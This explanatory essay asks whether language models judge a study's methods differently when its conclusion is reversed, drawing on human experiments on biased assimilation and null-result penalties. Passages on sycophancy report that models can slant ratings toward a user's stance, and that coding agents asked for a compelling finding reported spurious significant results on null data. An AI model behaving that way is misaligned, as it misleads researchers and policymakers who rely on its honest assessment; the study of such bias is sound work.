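# Do language models judge a study's methods differently when its conclusion is reversed?

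## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large amount of text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Scientists use them to read papers, write analysis code and comment on manuscripts. Some of that work involves judging a study's methods: how many people took part, what the researchers compared them with, how they measured the outcome and when they ended the study. The study's result usually shouldn't affect that judgement.

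Researchers can use a conclusion-swap test to check whether a language model judges a study's methods differently when the conclusion is reversed. They show the model two versions of a study with the same methods and opposite results, then compare its ratings of the methods. Psychologists have run tests of this kind on people for decades.

### An invented study of a crime policy

Suppose a city offers people leaving jail a year of help with rent and wants to know how this affects crime. Researchers recruit 200 people and randomly assign 100 to get the help and 100 to a comparison group that gets the usual services. They count how many people in each group are rearrested within a year. Before they begin, they write down a stopping rule: they will recruit 200 people, follow each for a year, and analyse the data once.

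In one version of the report, the police re-arrest 30 of the 100 people under the policy and 45 of the 100 in the comparison group, and the researchers conclude that the policy cut crime. In the other version, the two numbers are swapped and the researchers conclude that the policy raised crime. Everything else is the same.

A fair reviewer may well say that 200 people are too few. Researchers usually judge this by statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the policy lowers the re-arrest rate from 45% to 30%, a study of 200 people has about a 59% chance of detecting the change. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which here would require about 325 people. With 200 people, the chance of detecting a smaller change, from 45% to 40%, is only about 11%.

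The same arithmetic gives 59% for a rise from 30% to 45%. The complaint about sample size is therefore equally valid in both versions, and a reviewer who makes it in one should make it in the other. A reviewer who calls 200 people "a respectable sample" when crime fell and "far too few for such a claim" when crime rose has applied two standards to the same number. The test needs both versions because either remark could seem reasonable in a single review.

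Whether a study "detects" an effect, in the technical sense used here, depends on its p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the policy had no effect. The p-value is about 0.03 in both versions of the crime study. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If the policy does nothing, a correct test gives a p-value below 0.05 no more than 5% of the time.

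The guarantee holds only if the researchers chose their analysis before they saw the data, and the stopping rule helps protect it. Researchers who checked the results after every 20 people, and stopped as soon as the p-value dropped below 0.05, would have several chances of a false alarm. Choosing what to analyse after seeing the data can also break the guarantee. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes an analyst who studies a minimum wage and looks at teenagers and adults before deciding which group to report. If the analyst picks teenagers because the effect looked larger there, the p-value for teenagers no longer carries the 5% guarantee, even if the analyst did every calculation correctly and described it honestly.

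In a third version of the crime study, the police re-arrest 36 people on the policy and 39 in the comparison group, and the p-value is about 0.66. This is a null result, a finding of no statistically significant effect. It may mean that the policy does nothing, or that the study had too little data to show what the policy does. The 95% range of uncertainty runs from a fall of about 16 percentage points in the re-arrest rate to a rise of about 10, so the study settles very little. Reviewers are quick to bring up the sample size when a result is null. But the study had the same 200 people, and the same power to detect any given effect, before anyone knew the result.

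### Methods, truth and importance

A methods rating covers the sample size, the comparison group and how people came to be in it, the measurement of the outcome, and the rule for stopping. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, an agreed guideline for reporting randomised trials, lists the minimum 30 items that readers need to judge a trial. They include the trial's registration date and where to find the protocol and statistical analysis plan, which let a reader check that the stopping rule came before the results. CONSORT is a standard for reporting, so a weak trial can meet it by describing its weaknesses in full.

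Whether the conclusion is true is a separate question, and a judge's answer may properly depend on the result and on the prior, which is how probable the judge thought the claim was before seeing the study. Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the policy cuts crime rather than raises it (leaving aside the possibility of no effect), and the data in each version are ten times as likely under that version's conclusion as under the opposite one. After the first version, the odds become 40 to 1, and the reviewer is about 98% confident that the policy cuts crime. After the second, they become 4 to 10, and the reviewer is about 71% confident that the policy raises it. The reviewer has good reason to believe the first report more than the second, even while giving both sets of methods the same credit.

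A study's importance can also change with its result. A finding that rent support increases crime might lead the city to cancel a programme, while the opposite finding might only confirm what officials already planned to do. An editor could reasonably prefer to publish the first.

Peer review, the assessment of research by other researchers in the field, combines these questions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as evaluating the "correctness, novelty, and significance" of a piece of work, where "significance" means importance rather than statistical significance. A reviewer's overall score can therefore change with the conclusion for legitimate reasons. Many experiments on language models record only an overall score or a recommendation to accept. A change in either is weaker evidence of a double standard than a change in a rating of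 the sample size or the controls.

The rule that the methods rating should not change has one exception. Occasionally the result itself is a sign that something went wrong. If the police had re-arrested none of the 100 people on the policy, a careful reviewer would want to know whether the researchers had matched names to police records properly.

### How much researchers rely on models

The question now matters in practice because researchers use models for a good deal of their analysis. Much of this work goes through coding agents, which are systems that use a language model to open files, write and run code, check the output and try again. Gunsilius and colleagues report that 20% of quantitative social scientists, including 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents in early 2026.

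Those figures come from a survey of 1,260 people reported in *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered them access to paid Claude accounts. Its researchers state that the sample is not representative and expect that it leans towards heavier users of AI, a caution that Gunsilius and colleagues leave out. "Regularly" meant more than once a week, and the question covered only tools that run in a computer's command line. Use varied by field, from 39% in economics and 25% in political science to 6% in public health and 4% in education.

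So 20% was probably too high for social scientists as a whole in March 2026, though it may well be too low by now. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, compared with about $4.4 billion in 2025, but most of that spending presumably has little to do with science.

Ordinary chatbots were much more widely used, and 81% of respondents in the same survey had used generative AI in their research. Among the AI users, the most common purpose was writing code to analyse quantitative data, reported by 97% of those with coding agents and 77% of the others. Editing prose came next, followed by advice on methods and background on earlier research. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports similar answers from a separate survey of 322 members of the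 American professional association for people who study public policy, the likely readers of a report like the one on rent support. In the past year, 84% had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis and 29% had used AI coding tools.

Usage records also support this. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in the general Claude products and 48.1% in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to a Korean digest of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). These are percentages of sessions, not of scientists, and a language model classified the sessions.

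Fewer figures exist on how often scientists ask a model to judge a study. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. More than a quarter of these scientists had used AI to evaluate manuscripts, according to a report in a Chinese science newspaper (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). They had all signed up for an AI product, so the share among scientists in general is probably lower. At one large machine-learning conference, 22.5% of reviewers who were forbidden to use models told Kim and colleagues that they had used them anyway.

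Models also judge texts without a scientist reading along. Developers and researchers often use a large language model (LLM) to score or compare texts, including other models' answers. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. A program that uses an LLM judge to sort hundreds of papers by quality would apply any double standard the judge has to all of them.

### Three things that could move the rating

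If a model does rate the methods of the two crime studies differently, there are at least three possible reasons.

The first is the model's own prior, meaning the probability it gives a claim when asked about it before seeing the study. A model trained on many texts in which help with housing reduces reoffending may give a high probability to "the policy cuts crime". It might then look harder for faults in the version of the study where crime rose, even if the user has expressed no opinion.

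Another is the user's stance, which is the conclusion the user states or hints that they believe or want. A city official might write, "We are hoping to extend this programme. Is the study any good?" Preference training is a known reason to expect models to respond to such a hint. Developers usually do this training after a model has learned to predict text. People, or a model used in their place, compare the model's answers and mark the better one, and the developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. People tend to like agreement, so a model can learn to agree when it shouldn't.

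Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. The term describes a pattern in the answers and implies nothing about intentions. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that researchers use the term for different things. Some of the papers deal with agreement with a user's position, and others with flattery or comfort directed at the user as a person. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on another about personal advice. Of the 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed a good deal about which behaviours count.

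A slanted methods rating would often be a less studied kind of sycophancy. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with models that openly give up a correct answer in favour of a user's error. Only 16 dealt with models that favour the user's opinion less openly, through framing, hedging or a selective choice of evidence. For example, a model could list four weaknesses of the unwelcome crime study and one of the welcome study without writing anything false. A model could therefore do well on the common tests of sycophancy and still slant its methods ratings.

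A user may know something the model doesn't, so it can be hard to say how far the model should move towards the user's opinion. Ye and colleagues describe one proposal, which is to count only the part of the shift that exceeds what a rational reasoner would make on the same evidence as sycophancy. The crime study is a fairly simple case. The rational shift is zero, because the official's hopes are not evidence about whether 200 people are enough.

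Some evidence suggests that a user's wording can affect a model's choice of methods as well as its opinions. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that subtle changes in a prompt could nudge coding agents towards specification search, which means trying several defensible analyses and choosing among them after seeing their results. In their experiment, the search leaned towards confirming a hypothesis. However, the agents were analysing data themselves, not rating another person's study.

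The remaining source of pull is statistical significance. Whatever the topic and whatever the user wants, a model might treat a p-value of 0.03 as a sign of competent work and a p-value of 0.66 as a sign of mistakes. Agents can favour significant results when the request encourages it. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant p-values between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for an analysis fixed in advance. This again shows what agents choose to report rather than how they would judge someone else's null result.

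In everyday use the three pulls often favor the same result. The official hopes that the policy works, the model's prior already favors that conclusion, and the study finds a significant fall in crime. If the model then praises the methods, nobody can tell which of the three was responsible, or whether the methods deserved the praise. The versions of the crime study make it possible to separate the pulls. The p-value is 0.03 in both the "cut crime" and "raised crime" versions, so significance cannot explain a change in the rating between them. If the user expresses no view, the prior becomes the most likely explanation. Adding the official's sentence to an otherwise identical request shows the effect of the user's stance. The null version is harder to use, because if the model's prior favors the policy, "no significant effect" is contrary to that prior as well as non-significant. To separate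 those two effects, a researcher also needs claims on which the model has no strong prior either way.

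## How people rate the same methods when the result changes

### Two invented studies of the death penalty

In the best-known experiment on this question, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*) recruited 48 Stanford students, 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

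The two studies also used different methods. One followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. A student might think one method better whatever its result, so Lord and colleagues counterbalanced them. For half of the students, the study over time found deterrence and the comparison of states did not. For the other half, the results were swapped. Across all students, each method appeared equally often with each conclusion, so a preference for one method could not explain a difference between the average ratings. Lord and colleagues also varied which conclusion came first.

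Each student saw a card with a study's result, then a card describing its method and critics' objections. The student then rated how well the researchers had done the study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other study, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Each of these differences is an agreement gap, which is the average methods rating when the result agrees with a belief or wish, minus the average when it conflicts.

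In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people and found gaps of about the same size.

| Readers | Rating of the study that found deterrence | Rating of the study that found none | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 (24) | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| Opponents, 1979 (24) | −2.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Supporters, 2014 (50) | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
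| Opponents, 2014 (68) | −0.56 | 2.25 | 2.81 |

The scale runs 16 points from bottom to top, so the gaps cover between a tenth and a fifth of it.

Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives two camps further apart, because their students reported feeling more strongly after reading both studies. That idea made the paper famous, but it has held up less well. Guess and Coppock object that the 1979 experiment had no comparison group that read a different mix of evidence. When they randomly varied how much evidence people read for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that polarisation is real but infrequent. The slanted ratings are much easier to reproduce, and Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*,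 found them substantial across four studies. People can evidently rate an unwelcome study's methods poorly and still be swayed by its results, so experiments on models need to measure ratings of methods separately from changes in belief.

The effect appears even when participants aren't recruited for strong political views. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's result before reading the report. Those whose prediction matched the reported result rated the study's methodology more highly.

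### Journal reviewers, scientists and ethics boards

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested whether training keeps reviewers from judging a study's methods by its results. He recruited 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology, a school that makes heavy use of rewards, and sent them a short manuscript about an invented experiment in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. Some psychologists argued at the time that such prizes destroy a child's own interest in the task, but most behaviourists denied this.

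In one version, the rewarded children kept their interest after the prizes stopped. Mahoney made the opposite version by swapping the data and labels of the rewarded children with those of children who had played with the same things without prizes. Both versions had the same introduction and methods. Reviewers rated the methods an average of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the result supported behaviourism, and 2.4 when it didn't.

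Another group saw only the introduction and methods. Their average results-blind rating, meaning a rating of the methods given before the results are shown, was 3.4, which falls between the other two groups' averages. This is consistent with reviewers marking the welcome study up and the unwelcome one down, but the groups were too small to establish either effect. Only 12 reviewers returned the welcome version and 14 the unwelcome one. The difference between those two groups just reached statistical significance, but a joint comparison of the methods ratings in all five of Mahoney's groups did not.

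The ratings were also very noisy. Reviewers who were asked to predict their agreement with one another about the methods expected a score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual score was 0.03.

Mahoney got a second measure by accident, through a typing error in the manuscript. According to the manuscript, the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results then showed data for twelve. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read the welcome result pointed out the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome one. So the reviewers seem to have read the unwelcome study more carefully, as well as marking it more harshly.

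Mahoney had no reviewers from the opposing camp, and he inferred his reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for. Koehler (1993) addressed both problems in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* by writing to parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, and to members of sceptics' organisations. Each person received a report of an invented telepathy experiment in which a "receiver" tries to identify what a "sender" elsewhere is looking at. The result was positive or negative, and the methods were good or bad. The bad version was a planted-flaw control, which includes a real methodological error to check that the judge notices methods at all.

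According to Ersby's *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blogger's summary of the paper, 38% of 195 parapsychologists and 30% of 131 sceptics replied (roughly 74 and 39 people). Both groups gave better ratings to the experiment whose result matched their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was not statistically significant. A sceptic may have some reason to suspect a hidden error in an experiment that appears to demonstrate telepathy. In the written comments, the well-designed experiment did not receive significantly fewer negative remarks than the badly designed one.

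In *Seeing What You Believe*, Kares, Vesper and colleagues gave 723 psychology students summaries of invented studies with left-leaning or right-leaning findings and strong or weak methods. The students found politically agreeable research more credible, but the quality of the methods also strongly affected their ratings. A judge can therefore pass a test for detecting planted flaws and still rate studies higher when it agrees with their conclusions.

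In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) reported a similar preference among psychologists, who rated invented abstracts more highly when the conclusion matched their own views. Abstracts usually contain little detail about methods, however, so readers have to guess at much of a study's quality, and the conclusion may influence their guess.

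Ethics boards review studies before there are any results. Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985), in *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research*, sent invented research proposals to 157 university ethics boards, which protect study participants. Some proposals were politically sensitive, such as those that aimed to document hiring discrimination, and others used a similar procedure to study something uncontroversial. The boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive proposals, mainly because of the political impact the findings might have. This experiment is less like a conclusion-swap test than the others, because the boards were deciding whether to allow the studies rather than rating their methods. But it suggests that hiding a study's results won't remove the influence of a conclusion the judge can already guess.

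### When the result is null

Both versions in Mahoney's main comparison reported a clear effect. A null result may lower a rating even when the reader has no stake in the outcome. Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested this on reviewers for two journals of bone and joint surgery, using an invented trial of antibiotics. All patients in the trial received a dose before their operation, and half continued for another 24 hours. One version of the manuscript reported that one treatment worked better, and the other reported no difference. Science News reported in *Journal bias* that Seth Leopold, the surgeon who led the research, chose the topic because either result would matter equally to doctors.

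Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review. They recommended publishing the positive version 97.3% of the time and the no-difference version 80.0%. They also gave the methods section a higher average score in the positive version (8.24 versus 7.53), although it was word for word the same in both. Reviewers might defend the gap in recommendations by saying that positive findings are more interesting, but that wouldn't justify scoring identical methods differently.

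Emerson and colleagues planted five errors in both versions. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference manuscript and 0.41 in the positive one. Mahoney's accident had suggested the same pattern with 26 reviewers, and this experiment confirms it with many more. Even reviewers of the no-difference manuscript missed more than four of the five errors on average, so their extra scrutiny did not amount to good reviewing.

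The preference for positive results varied between the two journals. At one, Science News reported, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% the no-difference version. At the other, the figures were 97% and 90%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A later field experiment by Elson and colleagues (2020), who sent dummy submissions to psychologists, also found weaker effects. Discover noted that the few earlier studies with similar designs had generally found larger ones. How much reviewers penalize null results may therefore depend a good deal on the field and the journal.

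Economists also penalise null results. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 researchers short descriptions of studies and randomly varied the main finding. One described a trial that gave 594 students from low-income families $8,000 each towards college. In the null version the money raised the graduation rate by 1.1 percentage points, and in the other version by 6.6. Both versions had the same sample and the same standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance.

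The economists thought a study was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published when its result was null, and they rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower. (The standard deviation measures how widely ratings are spread, so it can be used to compare gaps on different scales.) Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did. Only 3.4% of the economists invited took part, so they may not be typical of the profession, but this does not undermine the comparison between the two versions.

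An economist rating a study's "quality" might include how much can be learned from its result. Chopra and colleagues therefore asked 95 graduate students and early-career researchers how precisely each study had estimated its effect, which is close to a question about methods. The right answer was the same in both versions, but respondents rated the null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise, apparently because many of them took a non-significant result to be a badly measured one.

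The way a paper presents its numbers seems to affect how likely this mistake is. When the description gave a p-value instead of a standard error, the penalty on quality grew by about a third of a standard deviation. Some descriptions also included a forecast by experts, to test whether economists penalized null results because they had expected an effect. When a null result contradicted the forecast, economists rated its chance of publication a further 6.3 points lower, but the forecasts made no clear difference to their ratings of quality.

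*Publication Bias in Academic Decision-Making in Clinical Psychology* (2025) describes four experiments in which 303 researchers judged 16 invented abstracts. They thought non-significant results were less likely to be submitted, read or cited, but showed no such bias against results that contradicted the study's hypothesis. The researchers were predicting what would happen to a paper rather than rating its methods, and the hypothesis was the invented study's, not their own. Still, the experiments suggest that non-significant results and results that contradict a hypothesis should not be grouped together as "negative".

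### Skin cream and gun control

People can also misread the result itself when they don't like it. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers and asked what it showed. In one version, the numbers came from a test of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse.

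Kahan and colleagues showed each participant a single table of results. In one version, 75% of the people who used a cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm. It can appear to work at first glance because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of users who improved. Other versions used the same numbers to show whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings to reverse the correct answer. Overall, 59% of participants answered incorrectly.

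Participants' politics made no meaningful difference to their answers about skin cream. When the table was about gun control, they were more likely to read it correctly if the correct answer suited their side. This is an example of motivated reasoning, in which people change their standards depending on whether they like the conclusion.

Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy, or skill with numbers, and found a larger gap among more numerate people. In their statistical model, the gap was 45 percentage points for people who got seven of nine test questions right and 25 points for people who got three right. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so it could have been quite small. They proposed that numerate people do the full calculation when the obvious answer is unwelcome, and stop at the obvious answer when they like it.

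Later studies mostly support the political gap but not the claim about numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found motivated reasoning but no sign that it was stronger in more numerate people. When they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. In a reply, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether the study was a convincing replication, since Ballarini and Sloman were mainly testing ways to reduce the bias.

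Other studies have since weakened that complaint. Baker, Valentine and colleagues, in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave each participant several data problems. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the size of this advantage did not depend on their numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. Kahan's experiment is therefore not proof that more capable reasoners, human or otherwise, are more biased.

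The experiment also differs from a conclusion-swap test because participants did not rate the design of the gun study. A participant who misread the table could still have rated the methods fairly if asked.

### The average effect, and what to compare models with

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) combined 51 experiments on political bias, with more than 18,000 participants. In each experiment, people judged information that was the same except for which side it favoured. The average correlation between how well the information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.245. With two groups of equal size, that is a gap of about half a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen rating of welcome information would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of unwelcome information about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The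 correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

Baron and Jost (2019) disputed this last finding in *False Equivalence*. They argued that the researchers behind the 51 experiments had chosen their topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between the two sides. They also denied that the gap is an irrational bias, because the experiments set no standard for an accurate judgement. The average could also be too high if experiments that found no bias were harder to publish, as the work on null results would suggest.

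The average mixes different kinds of judgement, which is a bigger drawback for a comparison with models. Many of the 51 experiments did not ask about a study's methods, so the average of half a standard deviation is not a human benchmark for a model's ratings of methods.

The death penalty experiment is a better comparison for the effect of belief. People on both sides of the issue rated how well a study had been done, and the results were much the same when the experiment was repeated 35 years later. A researcher could give the same materials to a model. But the participants were chosen for their firm views, so a model with a weak prior should show a smaller gap in ratings than they did, even if it is just as prone to bias.

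For null results, the surgical reviewers are the closest match because they rated a methods section that was identical in both versions. The p-value that Emerson and colleagues reported implies a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, close to the 0.37 that Chopra and colleagues found for quality among economists. The agreement may be partly luck because the two groups answered different questions, but 0.4 is a reasonable first guess at how far a null result lowers an expert's opinion of the same work. Mahoney's gap was about twice as large, at 0.8 standard deviations, but it comes from 26 people and is too uncertain to use as a target. The planted errors are also useful because a researcher can count how many a model finds in each version without interpreting a rating.

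## When a different rating is justified

Some of the rating gaps in those experiments may be defensible. A reader who is confident that rent support cuts crime can argue that a study in which crime rose may well contain a hidden mistake, as a sceptic might argue about a study of telepathy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far this argument holds.

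### How a surprising result counts against a study

The argument assumes that some studies have flaws a reader can't see in the report, such as a mistake in matching names to police records, and that studies without such flaws reach the right answer more often. It also assumes that the reader has good reason to think the claim is true. If these assumptions hold, flawed studies contradict the claim more often than sound ones do, so a reader should trust a study less when its result contradicts the claim.

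Suppose the reader is 90% confident that the policy cuts crime and thinks 70% of studies like this one are sound. Suppose also that sound studies are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time.

A sound study can contradict the claim in two ways. Either the claim is true and the study happens to be wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), or the claim is false and the study is right (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). Together these make 0.18, while an unsound study contradicts the claim with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives:

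P(sound, given a result against the claim) = (0.7 × 0.18) / (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.126 / 0.276 ≈ 0.46

P(sound, given a result for the claim) = (0.7 × 0.82) / (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.574 / 0.724 ≈ 0.79

So this reader may rate the study's soundness at 0.79 in one version and 0.46 in the other, although every word about the methods is the same. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) describes a manager who has heard from a dozen people that an employee does poor work, and then hears one more co-worker praise the employee. The manager had no reason beforehand to trust this co-worker less than the others, but now it seems likely that the co-worker is a poor judge or saw the employee on an unusually good day.

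The size of the shift depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows the probability that the study is sound when each assumption is changed on its own.

| Assumptions | Before the result | After a result for the claim | After a result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| The prior is 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| The prior is 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% of studies are sound | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
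| Unsound studies support the claim 90% of the time, whether or not it is true | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

With a prior of 0.5, neither result is surprising, so neither affects the reader's trust in the study. The prior also has to be well founded. If the evidence supports a prior of only 0.6 but the reader holds 0.9, most of the fall from 0.70 to 0.46 comes from overconfidence.

In the last row the shift goes the other way. Researchers who get the answer they expected may stop looking for mistakes, and in a field where that is common, bad studies tend to support the popular view. An unexpected result is then a reason to trust the study more. A reader who marks down surprising studies is therefore making an assumption about how studies go wrong that may be false.

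### Facts that the result can't change

The argument applies only to flaws that the reader can't see. The crime study's 59% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 30% depends on the sample size, the two rates and the significance threshold, not on how many people the police re-arrested. A prior of 0.9 doesn't change that chance, and neither would a stronger one.

Reviewers may be tempted to turn a vague suspicion into a definite complaint about something stated in the paper. A reviewer who thinks the researchers probably mishandled the police records should say so instead of objecting that 200 people are too few.

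A different rating can be justified when the question is whether the study had enough power to detect the policy's real effect, because the result is evidence about how large that effect is. If the question is whether the study had enough power to detect a fall of 15 percentage points, the answer is the same in every version.

### Counting the prior twice

A reader can lower their trust in a study by the right amount and still misjudge how likely the claim about the policy is to be true. On the original assumptions, a study supports the claim with probability 0.78 if the claim is true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 0.22 if it is false. A contrary result therefore divides the odds on the claim by about 3.5, from 9:1 to about 2.5:1, which lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.72. This calculation already allows for the chance that the study is unsound.

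Replacing the 0.70 with the lowered figure of 0.46 and then calculating from a prior of 0.9 is a mistake because it uses the prior twice, once to discredit the study and again as the starting point for the update. The probability then falls only to 0.81, about half as far as it should. One study on each side should cancel out and leave the probability at 0.90, but a reader who counts the prior twice ends up at about 0.95. That reader becomes more confident after reading mixed evidence, even without wanting either answer to be true.

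An LLM judge and an analyst can together count the same expectations twice. Suppose the judge scores the quality of a hundred studies after reading their results, and the analyst gives the higher-scoring studies more weight in a summary. If the analyst also starts from the expectations that influenced the judge's scores, those expectations affect the summary twice. Rating the studies without seeing their results avoids this problem.

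Even a study that fails to convince should change a reader's mind somewhat. Gerber and Green show this with a formula for numerical beliefs:

new estimate = old estimate + (reported effect − old estimate) × V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)

V₀ is the variance of the reader's belief, a measure of how unsure they are, and V₁ is the variance of the study's estimate. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the new estimate lies between the old one and the study's. For example, a reader might expect the policy to cut the re-arrest rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5. If the study reports a rise of 15 points, with a standard error of about 6.8, the reader's new estimate is a fall of about 1 point. The study has moved their estimate by about 9 points, though they may still call it unconvincing because they doubt that the policy raises crime.

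Gerber and Green also point out that "unconvincing" can mean either that a study used poor methods or that its conclusion is probably false. Readers asked how convincing a study is could answer in either sense, so their answers are weak evidence of a double standard.

### Looking harder at unwelcome studies

Readers also seem to search unwelcome studies more carefully for faults, as Mahoney's reviewers apparently did. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, defends part of this habit. In his example, Cebes, a character in Plato, doesn't believe in immortal souls and hears Socrates argue for them. Cebes might read the argument more closely because he suspects a mistake, and find a real one. His disbelief explains why he looked, but he rejects the argument because of the mistake, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in souls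 had found it. If Cebes instead reasoned that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false, Kelly would regard that as dogmatism, which he rejects in nearly all cases.

Kelly compares this with science, where researchers put more effort into explaining results that conflict with their theories than results that fit them. He thinks how long to spend on a study is a practical question, because the time could be spent on other things.

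Kelly is less forgiving of readers who simply give contrary studies less weight. Lord, Ross and Lepper defended their own students for this, writing that "there can be no real quarrel" with people who think a study is better because it agrees with a well-supported belief. Kelly replies that the order in which people meet the evidence shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe. But if readers discount whatever contradicts the view they already hold, the study they happen to read first gains an advantage.

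The objection rules out counting the prior twice, but not updating correctly. If a reader with a prior of 0.5 sees one study on each side, correct updating returns them to 0.5 whichever study comes first. A reader who counts the prior twice ends at 0.57 if the supporting study came first and at 0.43 if the opposing study did.

Kelly's defence of scrutinizing unwelcome findings more closely doesn't justify unequal ratings either. The criticism of the unwelcome version may be fair, while the welcome version's rating is too high because nobody looked as hard for the same flaw. Kelly himself thinks people who know about this habit should be less confident in the beliefs it has protected. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse for a language model, since a user can usually have it apply the same checklist to every study with little extra effort.

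### Can readers drift apart rationally?

The psychologists Hahn and Harris (2014) take the case for unequal trust further. They note that people in these experiments only read a report of a study, and that a surprising report is a reason to trust its source less. Two readers with different priors may therefore give the same pair of studies different weights, and neither has to treat the studies as cancelling out. They concede that judging sources this way sometimes goes badly wrong. In a simulation by Olsson (2013) that they describe, most of the simulated people converged on the truth, but some ended up believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who disagreed.

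Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* how the death penalty experiment could have made rational readers disagree more. Their imaginary reader Alice gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the death penalty deters murder, but only 0.2 to the claim that most experts believe it does. She assumes that if the experts are right, a study supports the truth 90% of the time, and that if they are wrong, their bias makes it equally likely to support either side. One study on each side is then more likely if the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably deny deterrence, the mixed evidence raises her confidence in it from 0.80 to about 0.88. Bob starts with the opposite beliefs, and his confidence in deterrence falls from 0.20 to about 0.12.

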